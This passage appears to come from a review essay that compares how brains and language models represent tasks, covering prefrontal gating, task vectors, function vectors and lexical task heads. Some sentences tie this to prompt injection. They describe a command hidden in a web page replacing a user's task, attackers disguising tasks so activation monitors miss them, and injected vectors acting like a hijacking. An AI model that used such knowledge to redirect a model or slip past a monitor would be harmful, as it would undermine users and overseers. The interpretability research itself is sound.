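In the earlier example, the input was the same in both tasks, so only the second term mattered. But k could stay at 0.5 in both tasks while the irrelevant pulse arrived as (0.5, −1). Its effect would still be 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. This pulse has the same strength as the relevant one but a different direction. A strong irrelevant signal in the decision circuit therefore rules out a filter that blocks the signal, but not an earlier stage that alters it.

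With only two numbers, a recording would reveal the reversed sign, but in a large population the change can be subtle. Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024), in *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, fitted two kinds of model directly to the 2013 recordings. In one, the task changed the dynamics but not the inputs, and in the other it changed the inputs but not the dynamics. Both fitted about equally well and reproduced the sideways pushes that had seemed to favour changed dynamics. A model in which the tasks differed only in their starting state fitted much worse.

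Pagan and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by building networks with every mixture of the mechanisms. All of these networks could do the task, and their averaged activity resembled the monkeys'. When the researchers trained 1,000 networks in the usual way, most relied on changed dynamics. The solution in Mante's network may therefore reflect how researchers train networks more than how monkeys do the task. The mathematical method used in 2013 also could not have detected changed inputs in that network.

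To distinguish the mechanisms in animals, Pagan and colleagues trained rats to judge either the location or the pitch of a rapid series of sounds, and recorded 3,495 neurons from seven of the rats. Because they knew when each sound occurred, they could trace its effect over time. If the task changes the input along the choice direction, the effects of relevant and irrelevant sounds should differ immediately. If the task changes the dynamics, or changes the input along other directions, the difference should grow gradually.

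All the rats did the task well, but some showed a fast difference and others a slow one, and a single rat could differ between location and pitch. The speed in the neurons also predicted how the rats weighed sounds at different times when they chose, with a correlation of −0.73, negative as the theory predicts. The method still cannot distinguish changed dynamics from the slower kind of input change. Silencing the recorded frontal area in three rats made them less accurate. This shows that the task depends on the area, but it doesn't show how the area selects what the task needs.

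Irrelevant input may still be suppressed early in other settings. Pagan and colleagues consider their data and Mante's incompatible with a complete block on such input, but they cite several studies that support one and call the matter unresolved. They suggest early suppression may vary between tasks and individuals.

### Separate and shared subspaces

Much recent work examines how the brain arranges several tasks at once. In *Task structure tailors the geometry of neural representations*, Bhandari and colleagues (2025) scanned 20 people who did about 2,000 trials of each of two tasks over ten days. In the hierarchical task, a spoken word or number determined which of two features of a picture mattered. In the flat task, the answer depended on the combination of all three features, so people could not ignore any of them.

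In the hierarchical task, a classifier could read the relevant picture feature from the left lateral prefrontal cortex with 54.7% accuracy in one context and 57.8% in the other, where chance is 50%. Its accuracy for the irrelevant feature was 51.0% and 50.0%, neither reliably above chance. The directions that carried the relevant features in the two contexts were nearly orthogonal, at 89.8 degrees apart on average. Noise pushes such estimates towards 90 degrees, but angles within a single context were reliably smaller.

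The flat task produced a richer local pattern. Among stimuli that shared an answer, the classifier could recover 14 of the 70 ways to split them into two equal groups, compared with 2 of 70 among stimuli that shared a context in the hierarchical task. Bhandari and colleagues conclude that the prefrontal cortex adapts its geometry to each task instead of using one general format.

One reviewer asked whether the experiment could have produced a different result, since the flat task leaves little room for compression. The journal's assessment called the evidence solid but requested a comparison with visual areas and a control for differences in performance. In the scanner, people made errors on 14% of flat trials and 8% of hierarchical ones. The relevant feature also determined the answer in the hierarchical task, so the classifier may have picked up people's decisions instead of what they saw.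 The monkey recordings have a similar confound.

Separate subspaces keep tasks from interfering with each other, but they also prevent one task from using what the brain has learned in another. Many tasks share parts. The review *Cognitive Control* gives the example of making coffee and making tea, which have some steps in common. In *Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces*, Tafazoli, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2025) found that monkeys' brains reuse such parts across tasks.

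The researchers trained two monkeys on three tasks with coloured shapes. In the first, the monkeys judged shape and answered by looking towards one end of a diagonal. In the second, they judged colour and answered on the same diagonal. In the third, they judged colour and answered on the other diagonal. The researchers recorded from five brain regions, including 480 neurons in the lateral prefrontal cortex.

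In prefrontal cortex, a classifier trained to read colour in one colour task also worked in the other, although the two required different eye movements. A classifier trained to read the response in the shape task also worked in the colour task with eye movements along the same diagonal. Both classifiers would have failed if each task used a fully separate subspace. Colour information appeared about 63 milliseconds before response information, and it predicted the later response only along the diagonal used in the current task. The task therefore seems to determine which response subspace the colour information enters. Other regions shared less colour information between tasks.

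Shared subspaces increase the potential for interference, and Tafazoli and colleagues found that the prefrontal cortex strengthened relevant features and weakened irrelevant ones. They could observe this as it happened because the monkeys received no cue that the task had changed and had to infer it from their rewards. The table shows how well classifiers performed in the colour task that shared a diagonal with the shape task, in sequences where the monkeys had last used that diagonal to judge shape.

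| What the classifier read | 40 trials after the switch | 110 trials after the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Current task, before the stimulus appeared | 42% | 54% |
| Colour | 64% | 69% |
| Shape | About 53% at first | 49% |

A stronger task signal before the stimulus was correlated with a stronger colour signal after it. The early-formation and control claims predict this order. But the monkeys were gaining experience with the new task throughout, and the researchers did not alter the task signal to test whether the colour signal would change.

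In the recordings, the brain also represented a task it was not using. While the monkeys did the task on the other diagonal, a classifier could still identify with 62% accuracy which of the remaining two tasks they had done before it.

### Deciding when the task may change

Most of these experiments and networks leave out how the brain stores a task. Mante's monkeys could see the task cue until it was time to answer, and the artificial networks received a task signal from the experimenters. When no cue is visible, the brain has to remember the task. Miller and Cohen suggested that dopamine helps determine when the stored goal changes.

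O'Reilly and Frank (2006), in *Making Working Memory Work*, built a computer model in which a separate signal controls this. The prefrontal cortex holds the information, and the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, determine when new information may enter. In simplified form,

new memory = g × input + (1 − g) × old memory

where g is 1 when the gate is open and 0 when it is closed. With the gate closed, a distracting input leaves the memory unchanged, however strong the input is. With the gate open, the input replaces what was there.

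The model has several such gates because it has to keep some information longer than the rest. O'Reilly and Frank tested it on a task in which digits and letters appear one at a time. The target is an X right after an A if the last digit was 1, and a Y right after a B if it was 2. The digit sets the task, so the model has to hold it across many letters while constantly updating its memory of the last letter. With a single gate, it would either lose the digit or fail to update the letter.

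As in Miller and Cohen's theory, dopamine lets the model learn from rewards when to open each gate. Learned gating makes the stored task hard to disturb by accident, but an input that resembles a real task cue can still open the gate and replace the task.

The gate controls only what enters the task memory, so a distraction it keeps out could still affect the response by another route, as a strong stimulus could in the Stroop network. A transformer has no built-in gate of this kind. Its later tokens can attend to earlier ones, so a new instruction can compete with an old one without overwriting it.

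## How language models form task representations

Unlike most of the artificial networks in these studies, a language model has to infer its task from text. In 2023, two research groups independently found activations that seem to represent the inferred task. Each group took activations from prompts that demonstrate a task through examples and inserted them while the model processed a prompt without examples. The model then did the demonstrated task.

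### Task vectors

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, proposed that in-context learning has two stages. The model compresses the examples into one vector, then applies the rule in that vector to the query, which is the item it has to answer. If S is the set of examples, x the query and T the model's answer, then

T(S, x) = f(x; θ), where θ = A(S)

Here A stands for the lower layers, which turn the examples into the task vector θ, and f for the upper layers, which combine θ with the query. This is a strong claim because every layer of a transformer can attend to both the examples and the query, so the architecture does not force the two stages to be separate.

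Hendel and colleagues therefore separated them by force. Suppose the task is to name capital cities and the query is Egypt.

1. Give the model examples followed by a different query, such as "France → Paris, Japan → Tokyo, Peru →". Using Peru keeps information about Egypt out of the vector.
2. Record the residual stream at the last arrow after layer L. This is θ.
3. Give the model a new prompt that contains only "Egypt →".
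4. Overwrite the residual stream at the arrow after layer L with θ, and let the remaining layers run.

If the model answers "Cairo", θ must have supplied the task, since the new prompt has no examples. The upper layers can get information about Egypt by attending to its token. The researchers chose L by trying every layer on separate data. The best L was a similar intermediate layer in LLaMA models with 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters.

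Across 18 simple tasks and seven models, this procedure kept about 80 to 90% of the accuracy that the models reached with examples in the prompt. With neither examples nor a vector, they reached only 10 to 20%. Vectors for the same task were more similar to each other than to vectors for different tasks, even when they came from different examples and dummy queries. The ten words that the vector for capital cities made most likely included "capital" and "cities", along with "Paris", "Madrid" and "London".

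The experimenters also injected vectors that conflicted with the examples in the prompt. In one test, the examples turned verbs into the past tense, but the injected vector came from a task that turns verbs into their "-ing" form. The model gave the "-ing" form 95% of the time. For two other pairs of tasks, it performed the injected vector's task 77% and 78% of the time. This resembles a hijacking because the original examples were still in the prompt and the upper layers could have attended to them. But the experimenters overwrote the activation directly, while an attacker who can only write text would have to get the model to produce the new vector itself.

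### Function vectors

Overwriting the residual stream at a position transfers everything stored there, including information unrelated to the task. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) looked for the components that write task information there. They focused on attention heads because these move information between positions.

For each task t and head j, they averaged the head's output at the last token over prompts that the model answered correctly. Call this average ā(j, t). They then spoiled the examples by shuffling the answers, as in "France → Tokyo, Japan → Santiago, Chile → Paris, Egypt →", which makes the model less likely to answer "Cairo". Finally, they replaced the output of one head with its average from the intact prompts and measured how far this restored the right answer y:

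effect of head j = P(y | shuffled prompt, head j set to ā(j, t)) − P(y | shuffled prompt)

If the replacement raised the probability of "Cairo" from 10% to 25%, the head's effect would be 0.15. Todd and colleagues averaged these effects over many tasks and kept the heads with the largest. In GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, they kept 10 of 448. The function vector is the sum of the average outputs of these heads:

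v(t) = Σ ā(j, t), summed over the selected heads j

The same heads are used for every task, and only their outputs differ. The researchers added v(t) to the residual stream at the last token of a new prompt, about a third of the way through the network. For comparison, they also tested adding the average of the whole residual stream. The table shows GPT-J's accuracy on six tasks, counting only queries it could answer with ten intact examples.

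| Prompt | No vector | Average residual stream | Function vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples with shuffled answers | 39.1% | 79.5% | 90.8% |
| No examples | 5.5% | 9.5% | 57.5% |

Prompts with shuffled answers are an easier test than prompts without examples, because they still show that every answer is a capital, even though they pair countries with the wrong cities. Without examples, the vector must also supply the information that the answer is a capital. It did this better in a larger model, Llama 2 70B, where it raised accuracy from 8.2% to 83.8%.

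Function vectors also work in ordinary prose. After the words "When you think of Netherlands," GPT-J wrote about tulips and windmills, but with the vector for capitals added, it wrote about Amsterdam. The vector for English-to-French translation came from single-word examples, yet it sometimes made the model translate the rest of the sentence as well.

Function vectors work partly by making a certain class of words more likely whatever the input, rather than by applying a rule. This accounts for much less of their effect in some tasks than in others. The vector for capitals, for example, decodes to city names such as Moscow and Bangkok. To test how much this matters, Todd and colleagues built new vectors that favoured the same 100 top words as the originals. The new vector for capitals reached 58% accuracy, against 83% for the original, so much of the original's effect could come from favouring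 city names. The new vector for antonyms reached only 5%, against 48%. Matching the originals across the whole vocabulary raised accuracy on antonyms to 40% but reduced it on capitals to 29%.

### The heads that few-shot learning needs

These injections do not show whether the model needs the same heads when it processes ordinary examples. An older theory attributed in-context learning to induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. If "Egypt Cairo" appears early in a text, an induction head makes "Cairo" more likely the next time "Egypt" appears.

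Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They scored every head on both mechanisms and took the top 2% for each. In seven models, the two sets had no heads in common, and in the others the overlap was 5 to 15%. But the scores were correlated, and in most models function-vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile by induction score. Removing induction heads could therefore lower accuracy simply because some of them also carry function vectors.

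To separate the effects of induction heads and function-vector heads, Yin and Steinhardt removed heads of one kind while sparing any in the top 2% of the other. They replaced each removed head's output with its average and tested the models on tasks they had not used to choose the heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads reduced accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads still caused a large drop in accuracy, and the gap between the two effects widened with model size.

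Earlier studies favoured induction heads partly because they used a different measure: how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads do matter more for this measure in all but the smallest models. Using earlier text is thus a broader ability than learning a task from examples, and the two depend on different heads.

The heads also develop at different times. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many function-vector heads had started as induction heads, but none changed from function-vector heads to induction heads. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that learning to copy helps models develop the more complex mechanism. Accuracy on few-shot tasks, which give the model a few examples, began to rise when the induction heads appeared,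 long before the function-vector heads appeared. Models must therefore have some way to learn from examples without strong function vectors.

Todd and colleagues' search requires a separate intervention for every head, and it selects heads because they raise the probability of the right answer. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, found a way to choose heads without intervening. They averaged how much attention each head pays from one vocabulary item to another, and used the averages to predict what the head adds to the residual stream. Then

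deviation = actual output − predicted output

A large deviation means that the head is responding to something particular to the prompt, such as its examples. Adler and colleagues selected the heads with the largest deviations and injected those deviations as function vectors. Accuracy was comparable to that of the causal search, and the selection needed only one forward pass of the model. This result makes it less likely that function vectors are a product of Todd and colleagues' search method. However, the same ranking also picks out heads that track position or content, so a large deviation is not specific to tasks.

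Early in training, Adler and colleagues could replace every head in three Pythia models with its average behaviour without worsening the models' predictions, but this stopped being true around the time induction heads appeared. These results fit Yin and Steinhardt's results on training.

### Instructions and examples

People mostly give assistants instructions, not lists of examples. If a model had one representation for each task, the instruction "Map a country to its capital city" would produce the same one as a list of countries and their capitals. To test this, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) extracted function vectors from instructions for 50 tasks (*Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*).

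An instruction has no answers to shuffle, so the researchers corrupted the prompt by replacing the instruction with a string of tokens to which the model assigned about the same probability, with ordinary text of similar length and probability, or with an instruction for a different task. They then looked for attention heads whose usual output restored the right answer, and averaged the results over the three kinds of replacement.

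On prompts without instructions or examples, adding a vector from an instruction raised the best models' accuracy from below 20% to above 50%. Davidson and colleagues had expected the method to fail, since people can word an instruction in many ways and the model might spread the task over many attention heads. Individual heads did have smaller effects for instructions than for examples.

The top attention heads for the two kinds of prompt were mostly different. Of the top 20 for each kind, only 4 were the same in Llama-3.1-8B and 7 in Llama-3.2-3B. The overlap in Llama-3.1-8B is still more than expected by chance, because two random sets of 20 from its 1,024 heads would share fewer than one on average. The cut-off at 20 may also hide some overlap, particularly for instructions, whose effects are less concentrated.

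The researchers then built mixed vectors by finding heads with one kind of prompt (instructions or examples) and taking those heads' outputs on the other kind. Heads found with instructions usually carried information from examples better than heads found with examples carried information from instructions. The instruction heads therefore seem to play a minor part in learning from examples, while the main example heads seem less useful for instructions.

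Adding both vectors usually worked better than adding either alone, which suggests that they contain different information. However, adding the same vector twice did about as well in some models, so part of the gain came just from intervening more strongly.

Training a model to follow instructions affects the two kinds of vector differently. Davidson and colleagues compared four versions of the open model OLMo 2 from successive stages of its training. Vectors from examples worked in all four. Vectors from instructions worked less well in the base version, which had only learned to predict text, and improved after training on sample answers and again after training on people's preferences. A final stage of reinforcement learning changed little.

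In three cases, a vector from the finished model also made the base model much more accurate at the task, but the Llama 3.2 models gained nothing or got slightly worse. The base models that improved could evidently use a task signal that they were poor at forming from an instruction.

### Tasks that one vector cannot carry

The examples so far all involve rules that run in one direction, from country to capital or from present to past. In *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested tasks that run in both directions. Their prompts mixed a rule with its reverse, as in "a → A, B → b, c → C, D →", where the right answer is "d". A model can do this when it has the examples, but they predicted that it could not with only a single task vector.

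Their prediction comes from a simplified transformer with linear attention. Such a model uses its examples to estimate a matrix W that turns an input x into an output y. With several examples, W is in effect a sum of terms of the form yᵢxᵢᵀ, one for each example. Dong and colleagues conjecture that an injected task vector acts like a single example (x₀, y₀) blended from the originals. In that case

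W = y₀x₀ᵀ, so Wx = y₀(x₀·x)

The expression in brackets is a single number, so every output is a multiple of y₀. If a rule works in both directions, then Wx = y and Wy = x, so x and y are both multiples of y₀ and y = cx for some number c. Applying W to both sides gives x = cy = c²x, so c is 1 or −1, and the only possible two-way rules are y = x and y = −x.

The results from Llama 7B match the prediction. The table gives the task vector's accuracy in each direction, then compares it with the accuracy of ten examples on the mixed task.

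| Task | Vector, forward | Vector, reverse | Vector, mixed | Examples, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower to upper case | 91% | 99% | 55% | 100% |
| Present tense to "-ing" form | 95% | 97% | 41% | 80% |
| Singular to plural | 78% | 89% | 51% | 76% |
| English to French | 84% | 70% | 35% | 54% |

With letters, the vector usually produced the right letter in the wrong case. It worked well for copying (98%) and antonyms (73%), which Dong and colleagues treat as y = x and y = −x. Mixed tasks are sometimes hard even with the examples present, as the French figures show, but accuracy fell much more with the vector than with the examples.

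The failure is well supported, but the explanation is less certain. Taken literally, the derivation also rules out many tasks that task vectors do well. If every output were a multiple of y₀, a task vector could not turn "a" into "A" and "b" into "B", because the vectors for "A" and "B" point in different directions. The derivation leaves out the nonlinear layers in real models, which presumably account for much of the success on these tasks.

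Some independent evidence supports the idea that the vector blends the examples. In Llama 7B, the last arrow drew on all the example answers just before the layer where injection works best. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* also reports that each example contributes a small task signal and that the model roughly adds these signals together, giving more weight to examples that make the task clear. On a mixed task, such a sum could contain "make upper case" and "make lower case" in about equal parts. A model with only the sum cannot look for the examples that resemble the query, as it could if it still had the examples.

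Dong and colleagues injected a different vector at every arrow in a prompt that also contained examples. With four examples, Llama 13B's accuracy on mixed tasks was 67.2% with the examples alone, 70.4% with one vector added, and 72.5% with a vector at every arrow, so the extra vectors helped only slightly.

### Training a vector directly

A poor result with an extracted vector can mean that no single vector would do, or that the method extracted a poor one. Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted*, separated these possibilities by training the vector itself. They left the model's weights alone and adjusted θ by gradient descent to minimise

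−log P(y | x, θ)

where y is the correct answer to the query x in a prompt without examples. Over seven tasks, the learned vectors reached 83% accuracy at the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, compared with about 37% for both kinds of extracted vector and a little under 80% for prompts with eight examples. One vector can therefore carry more than the extraction methods retrieve. The seven tasks did not include Dong and colleagues' mixed ones, so the result does not show that training would overcome that limit.

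Learned vectors also worked at an unusual position, the fourth token of the prompt, where they reached 78% and extracted vectors less than 3%. But gradient descent may have found a vector that the model never forms when it reads a prompt, whereas an extracted vector comes from the model's own processing of the task. Saglam, Hu and colleagues combine the two approaches in *Learning Task Representations from In-Context Learning*. They build the vector from the outputs of attention heads, as Todd and colleagues do, but use gradient descent to set each head's weight.

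Learned vectors hold some information about the answers rather than the task. Yang and colleagues trained a vector on SNLI, a task that asks whether one sentence follows from another, and applied it to six other tasks. It got at most 1.3% right on five of them and 46% on the sixth, RTE, which has the same two answers, "true" and "false". They take this to mean that vectors transfer between tasks when the answers overlap. But guessing between two answers would give about 50%, so the vector may have narrowed the model's choice to those two words without helping it pick the right one. Vectors trained for late layers also translated into words related to the answers, while those for early layers translated into unrelated words.

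### One representation or several

The term "task vector" has more than one meaning. It first referred to the difference between a model's weights before and after training on a task, and Hendel and colleagues later applied it to activations. *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2026) reports that even methods that use activations differ widely in where and how they extract the vector. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) counts a vector as successful if the model performs nearly as well with it as with the examples it came from, and better than with no examples. Several different vectors can pass this test for the same task in the same model, so passing it cannot show that the model has a single representation of the task.

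Tasks also have parts. Given the list "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France", a model can copy the first item, copy the last, or name the capital of either. Todd and colleagues combined function vectors for three of these tasks to get the fourth:

last capital = last copy + first capital − first copy

GPT-J got 60% of answers right with the combined vector, 15% with a vector extracted from examples of the fourth task, and 32% with ten examples in the prompt. The model therefore seems to represent which item to pick separately from what to do with it, much as the monkeys' prefrontal cortex reused its colour and response subspaces across tasks. Shi, Wei and Inoue (2026) found that in models that handle both images and text, adding vectors for subtasks also approximates the vector for a complex task. But combining vectors often fails. When the task was to translate the last word into French,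 accuracy was 6% with the combined vector and 45% with ten examples.

Instructions and examples could still lead to one common representation later in the model. Davidson and colleagues found a hint of this in the heads that both kinds of prompt use, where the outputs for instructions and for examples were more alike in later layers. They studied only function vectors, however, and say they cannot rule out a common representation that their method misses. Until someone finds one, "the task representation" is best understood as a role that several signals can fill, depending on how the prompt sets the task and how many parts the task has.

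This makes the replacement claim harder to test. Most of the evidence on task vectors comes from examples of one-word tasks, but the user's request for a summary and the command hidden in a web page are both instructions. An attack could also change one signal and leave another intact. Similarly, Davidson and colleagues expect that tasks an attacker has disguised will be hard to detect, because a vector extracted from one kind of prompt often works poorly in another.

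## How a task representation changes later computation

Adding a function vector can change which task a model does, but the changed answer does not show how the vector caused the change. The control claim requires a task signal that makes later parts of the model process the same input differently. Research into why a model's accuracy depends so much on prompt wording offers one candidate for this signal.

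### Heads that name the task

Llama 3.1 8B can be four times as accurate at finding antonyms for the same words with one prompt as with another. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) looks for the cause in 13 models, using 17 simple tasks such as naming a country's capital or the company that makes a product. Most of its detailed tests used the instruction-trained version of Llama 3.1 8B.

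The researchers examined each attention head with the logit lens, which turns an activation from the middle of the network into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The model normally does this only with its final vector. For "The capital city of Japan is", the top words for head 25 in layer 16 were "cities", "towns" and similar words. The same head gave "cities" for a list of countries and their capitals, and "companies" for a question about who makes a product. The researchers call such heads lexical task heads. Other heads, which they call retrieval heads, gave the answer itself, such as "Tokyo".

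The criterion for a lexical task head is loose. On at least 10% of prompts of a given style, one of the head's top ten words must be on a list of words that describe the task. The researchers wrote these lists, but they found similar heads when they used lists from three language models.

On average, instructions and examples shared 73% of a task's lexical task heads. For the same two kinds of prompt, Davidson and colleagues had found mostly different function-vector heads, which are largely separate from lexical task heads. Instructions and examples therefore share a task signal that earlier studies had not measured.

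To test what the signal does, Yang, Li and colleagues averaged each head's output over many prompts, which keeps "city" but averages out specific answers such as "Tokyo". They scaled up these averages and put them into the same heads while the model read a bare prompt such as "Japan:". This recovered between 10% and 90% of the model's performance, depending on the task. Averages from instructions worked about as well as averages from examples, but averages from a related task, such as naming the currency, did not work. On two-step tasks, such as finding the capital of the country where a landmark stands, the method recovered 12% to 50% of performance.

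Prompts that led to right answers activated more lexical task heads, and activated them more strongly, than prompts that led to wrong ones. Adding examples had the same effect, and in 14 of the 17 tasks activation rose along with accuracy. When the researchers strengthened these heads on prompts that had failed, the model got some of them right. More retrieval heads then produced the right answer, and each contributed more to that answer's score.

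In a test on programming problems, the researchers strengthened the "Python" heads while the model completed functions in JavaScript. A small increase changed nothing, a moderate one produced Python 90% of the time, and a large one made the model repeat the word "Python". In the printed example for the moderate setting, the Python appears inside JavaScript comments, which a computer ignores when it runs the program. The heads had changed the language of the code there, but the model was still fitting its output into a JavaScript file.

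### How examples produce the signal

In *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025) traced part of the route by which information reaches lexical task heads in Gemma 1 2B. They used sparse autoencoders, small networks that break an activation down into a few features, many of which people can interpret. Two kinds of feature mattered in prompts such as "hot → cold, big → small, fast →".

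Task-detection features activate just after the text completes a task, and 97% of their activation fell on the answers in the examples. Task-execution features activate just before the model has to do the task, and 90% of their activation fell on the arrows that precede the answers. Both kinds also activate in ordinary prose. In the phrase "hot and cold", the execution feature for antonyms activates on "and", just before "cold".

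Kharlapenko and colleagues then removed the detection features while holding the attention weights fixed. The matching execution features became much weaker for most tasks, which means that detection helps cause execution. The link was weak for two tasks, naming a person's profession and turning a verb into its "-ing" form. They also often found several competing features for one task, so removing a single feature may understate how much the model relies on detection.

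Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025), in *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, asked how Gemma 2 2B combines several examples. They cut the flow of information between chosen positions by replacing what one position receives from another with activations from a prompt of random words. The simplest possible circuit keeps only the flow from each question to its own answer and from all the answers to the last position. This circuit kept at least 85% of the full model's accuracy on three of five tasks, but less than 60% on the other two, naming capitals and capitalising words.

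The missing part was the flow of information between examples. In the lower layers, each example picks up information from earlier ones, such as that the answers so far are all cities. The higher layers then combine the examples at the last position, largely through function-vector heads. With both steps, the circuit recovered at least 90% of the full model's accuracy on every task.

Bakalova and colleagues also tested what information the answers pass on to the last position. Swapping in activations from other correct pairs did not hurt performance, so the model was not using the particular words. Swapping in activations from mismatched pairs such as "France, London" ruined performance on four tasks. The exception was naming an athlete's sport, which required only the information that the prompt paired athletes with sports.

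### Two tasks in one prompt

An example in a prompt can fit more than one task. Yang, Li and colleagues describe the prompt "Siri: Apple; Hwasong-6: North Korea; Bluesmobile:", where the intended task is to name each product's maker. The first pair fits only that task, but North Korea is both the maker of the Hwasong-6 missile and the country it comes from. The model answered "America" instead of the expected "Dodge", the company that built the car in the film *The Blues Brothers*.

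The researchers compared prompts that contained the missile with prompts that had a clear pair, such as "Gmail: Google", in its place. With the missile, fewer of the heads for naming a producer were active, and the active ones were weaker. The heads for naming a country were stronger. These task signals changed even though no text in the prompt told the model to change task.

A similar pattern appeared in a task with lists of numbers. Given the pairs "[2, 5] → 2" and "[3, 4] → 4", which show that the task is to pick the even number, the model did so 94% of the time on new lists. When the second pair was "[4, 3] → 4", the examples fitted both "pick the even number" and "pick the first number", and the model picked the even number 0% of the time. This is hardly an error, since the examples didn't favor either rule. The top words for the "even number" heads were also "pair", "two" and "duo",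 which may just describe a list of two numbers.

The comparison is suggestive but only correlational. The researchers did not test whether suppressing the heads for the competing task would restore the intended answer, and they describe this part of their work as exploratory.

Bakalova and colleagues provide causal evidence on how a model resolves such a conflict. They asked for the past tense of verbs, but seven of the ten examples used verbs such as "put" and "spread", whose past and present tenses look the same, so these examples also fit the task of copying a word. The full model still answered 95% of new items correctly. In the simple circuit, where information cannot pass between examples, accuracy fell from 93% on ordinary prompts to 56%, and most of the errors were copies.

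Replacing the information passed on from the three clear examples caused a drastic drop in accuracy, even when the replacements came from prompts in which every example was clear. The representations of the clear examples must therefore contain information from the neighbouring ambiguous examples that lets them override the copying signal. Replacing the information passed on from the ambiguous examples had little effect, which is evidence against the explanation that the clear examples change the ambiguous ones' representations from "copy" to "past tense".

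A model can hold evidence for two tasks and still do the right one, much as people in task-switching experiments usually give the right answer despite interference. So if a monitor finds a second task in a model's activations, the model has not necessarily been hijacked.

### Removing what the task does not need

*Mechanism of Task-oriented Information Removal in In-context Learning* (Cho, Yang et al., 2025) argues that examples also make the model discard information, whereas the accounts so far treat the task as something the examples add. Given only "Donald Trump, label:", a model may answer "President" when the intended label is "Male", because its activation contains information relevant to many tasks. On this account, examples help by removing the information that the intended task doesn't need.

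To show that removal could work, the researchers trained a filter and inserted it at the last token of prompts without examples. The filter multiplies the activation h by two matrices:

h′ = hAB

The filter's matrix A compresses h into a few numbers, and its matrix B expands them back to full size. Any information that A drops is lost, however strong it was, so the filter controls which information in h is passed on. Filters that kept only 0.7% of the dimensions raised accuracy from near zero to a high level. Llama 3.2 1B with a trained filter reached 88% accuracy at judging whether film reviews were positive or negative.

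The filter also adds information. When the required answers changed from "positive" and "negative" to "A" and "B", retraining only the second matrix gave 84% accuracy, while retraining only the first gave 0%. The second matrix evidently supplies the words for the answer, which accounts for part of the filter's success.

The model's own activations provide evidence that removal happens in ordinary prompts. As the number of examples grew, a larger share of the variation in the activations fell within the part the filter kept, mainly in the middle and late layers. Cho and colleagues identified the heads that contributed most to this change, called them denoising heads, and set their outputs to zero. The table gives accuracy with eight examples, averaged over six classification tasks.

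| Model and examples | Intact | Without denoising heads | Without random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, right label among the examples | 73% | 57% | 69% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, right label absent | 15% | 1% | 11% |
| Llama 3 8B, right label among the examples | 80% | 75% | 80% |
| Llama 3 8B, right label absent | 22% | 8% | 19% |

The loss was proportionally greatest when the right label was absent from the examples, because the model could not copy it. This resembles the suppression of irrelevant features that Flesch and colleagues found in people judging trees.

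The mechanism cannot explain how a model follows a user's request or a command on a web page, because instructions raised accuracy without producing the removal. The filter also failed when the task was to name a country's capital. Every country has its own capital, so the model has to keep the information that identifies the country, whereas a model classifying film reviews can discard most of what distinguishes one review from another.

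### Gating or an added push

Strengthening a task signal improves answers, but a model can combine a task with an input without any gating. *Summing Up the Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) studied how models complete sentences about an athlete's sport. Some attention heads read mainly the athlete's name and add facts about that person. Others read mainly "plays the sport of" and add the names of many sports, without favouring the right one. The model picks the right sport because both groups of heads support it. A third group reads both parts of the sentence, and its output could also be split into two separate contributions.

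Suppose "Japan" adds 3 to the scores of "Tokyo" and "yen", "Peru" adds 3 to the score of "Lima", and the task of naming capitals adds 3 to the score of every capital. When the task is to name Japan's capital, "Tokyo" scores 6 while "yen" and "Lima" score 3 each, so the model answers correctly. The table uses invented numbers to compare the score of "Tokyo" under this account and under gating.

| | Prompt about Japan | Prompt about Peru | Effect of the country |
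|---|---|---|---|
| Added push, naming capitals | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Added push, naming currencies | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Gating, naming capitals | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Gating, naming currencies | 0 | 0 | 0 |

To tell the two apart, an experimenter needs the score of "Tokyo" for both countries under both tasks.

In the experiments on lexical task heads, strengthening the task signal changed what the retrieval heads contributed. This rules out the simplest additive account, in which retrieval heads produce the same output whatever the task. However, Yang, Li and colleagues measured only the score of the right answer, so the retrieval heads might have been raising the scores of all answers of the right type. In a prompt about Japan's capital, for example, they might have come to support "Lima" as much as "Tokyo".

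Injected vectors also work through later attention heads. Yang, Cho and colleagues trained task vectors directly, then zeroed the outputs of the heads that relied most on a vector. This reduced performance far more than removing random heads, so most of the benefit did not come from the vector passing straight through to the output. These heads also attended more to the last positions in the prompt than random heads. But an indirect effect can still shift the output in the same way for every input, if the later heads' response to the vector doesn't depend on the input.

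*Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) reports that some attention heads support the right answer in one task and oppose it in another. One head opposed the right answer on two rule-based tasks, and shuffling the content it read weakened this opposition even though its attention weights stayed fixed. A head that carries a task signal can therefore have different effects depending on what else is in the prompt, as gating predicts. These results do not establish which signal causes the difference.

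Shan (2026), in *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer*, ran a stricter test on Qwen2.5 7B. It asks whether the difference between two operations on numbers can change the operation the model applies to letters. For example, the model is about to name the letter after "i", and the experimenter adds the difference between "number before 3" and "number after 3":

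new activation = h(after i) + h(before 3) − h(after 3)

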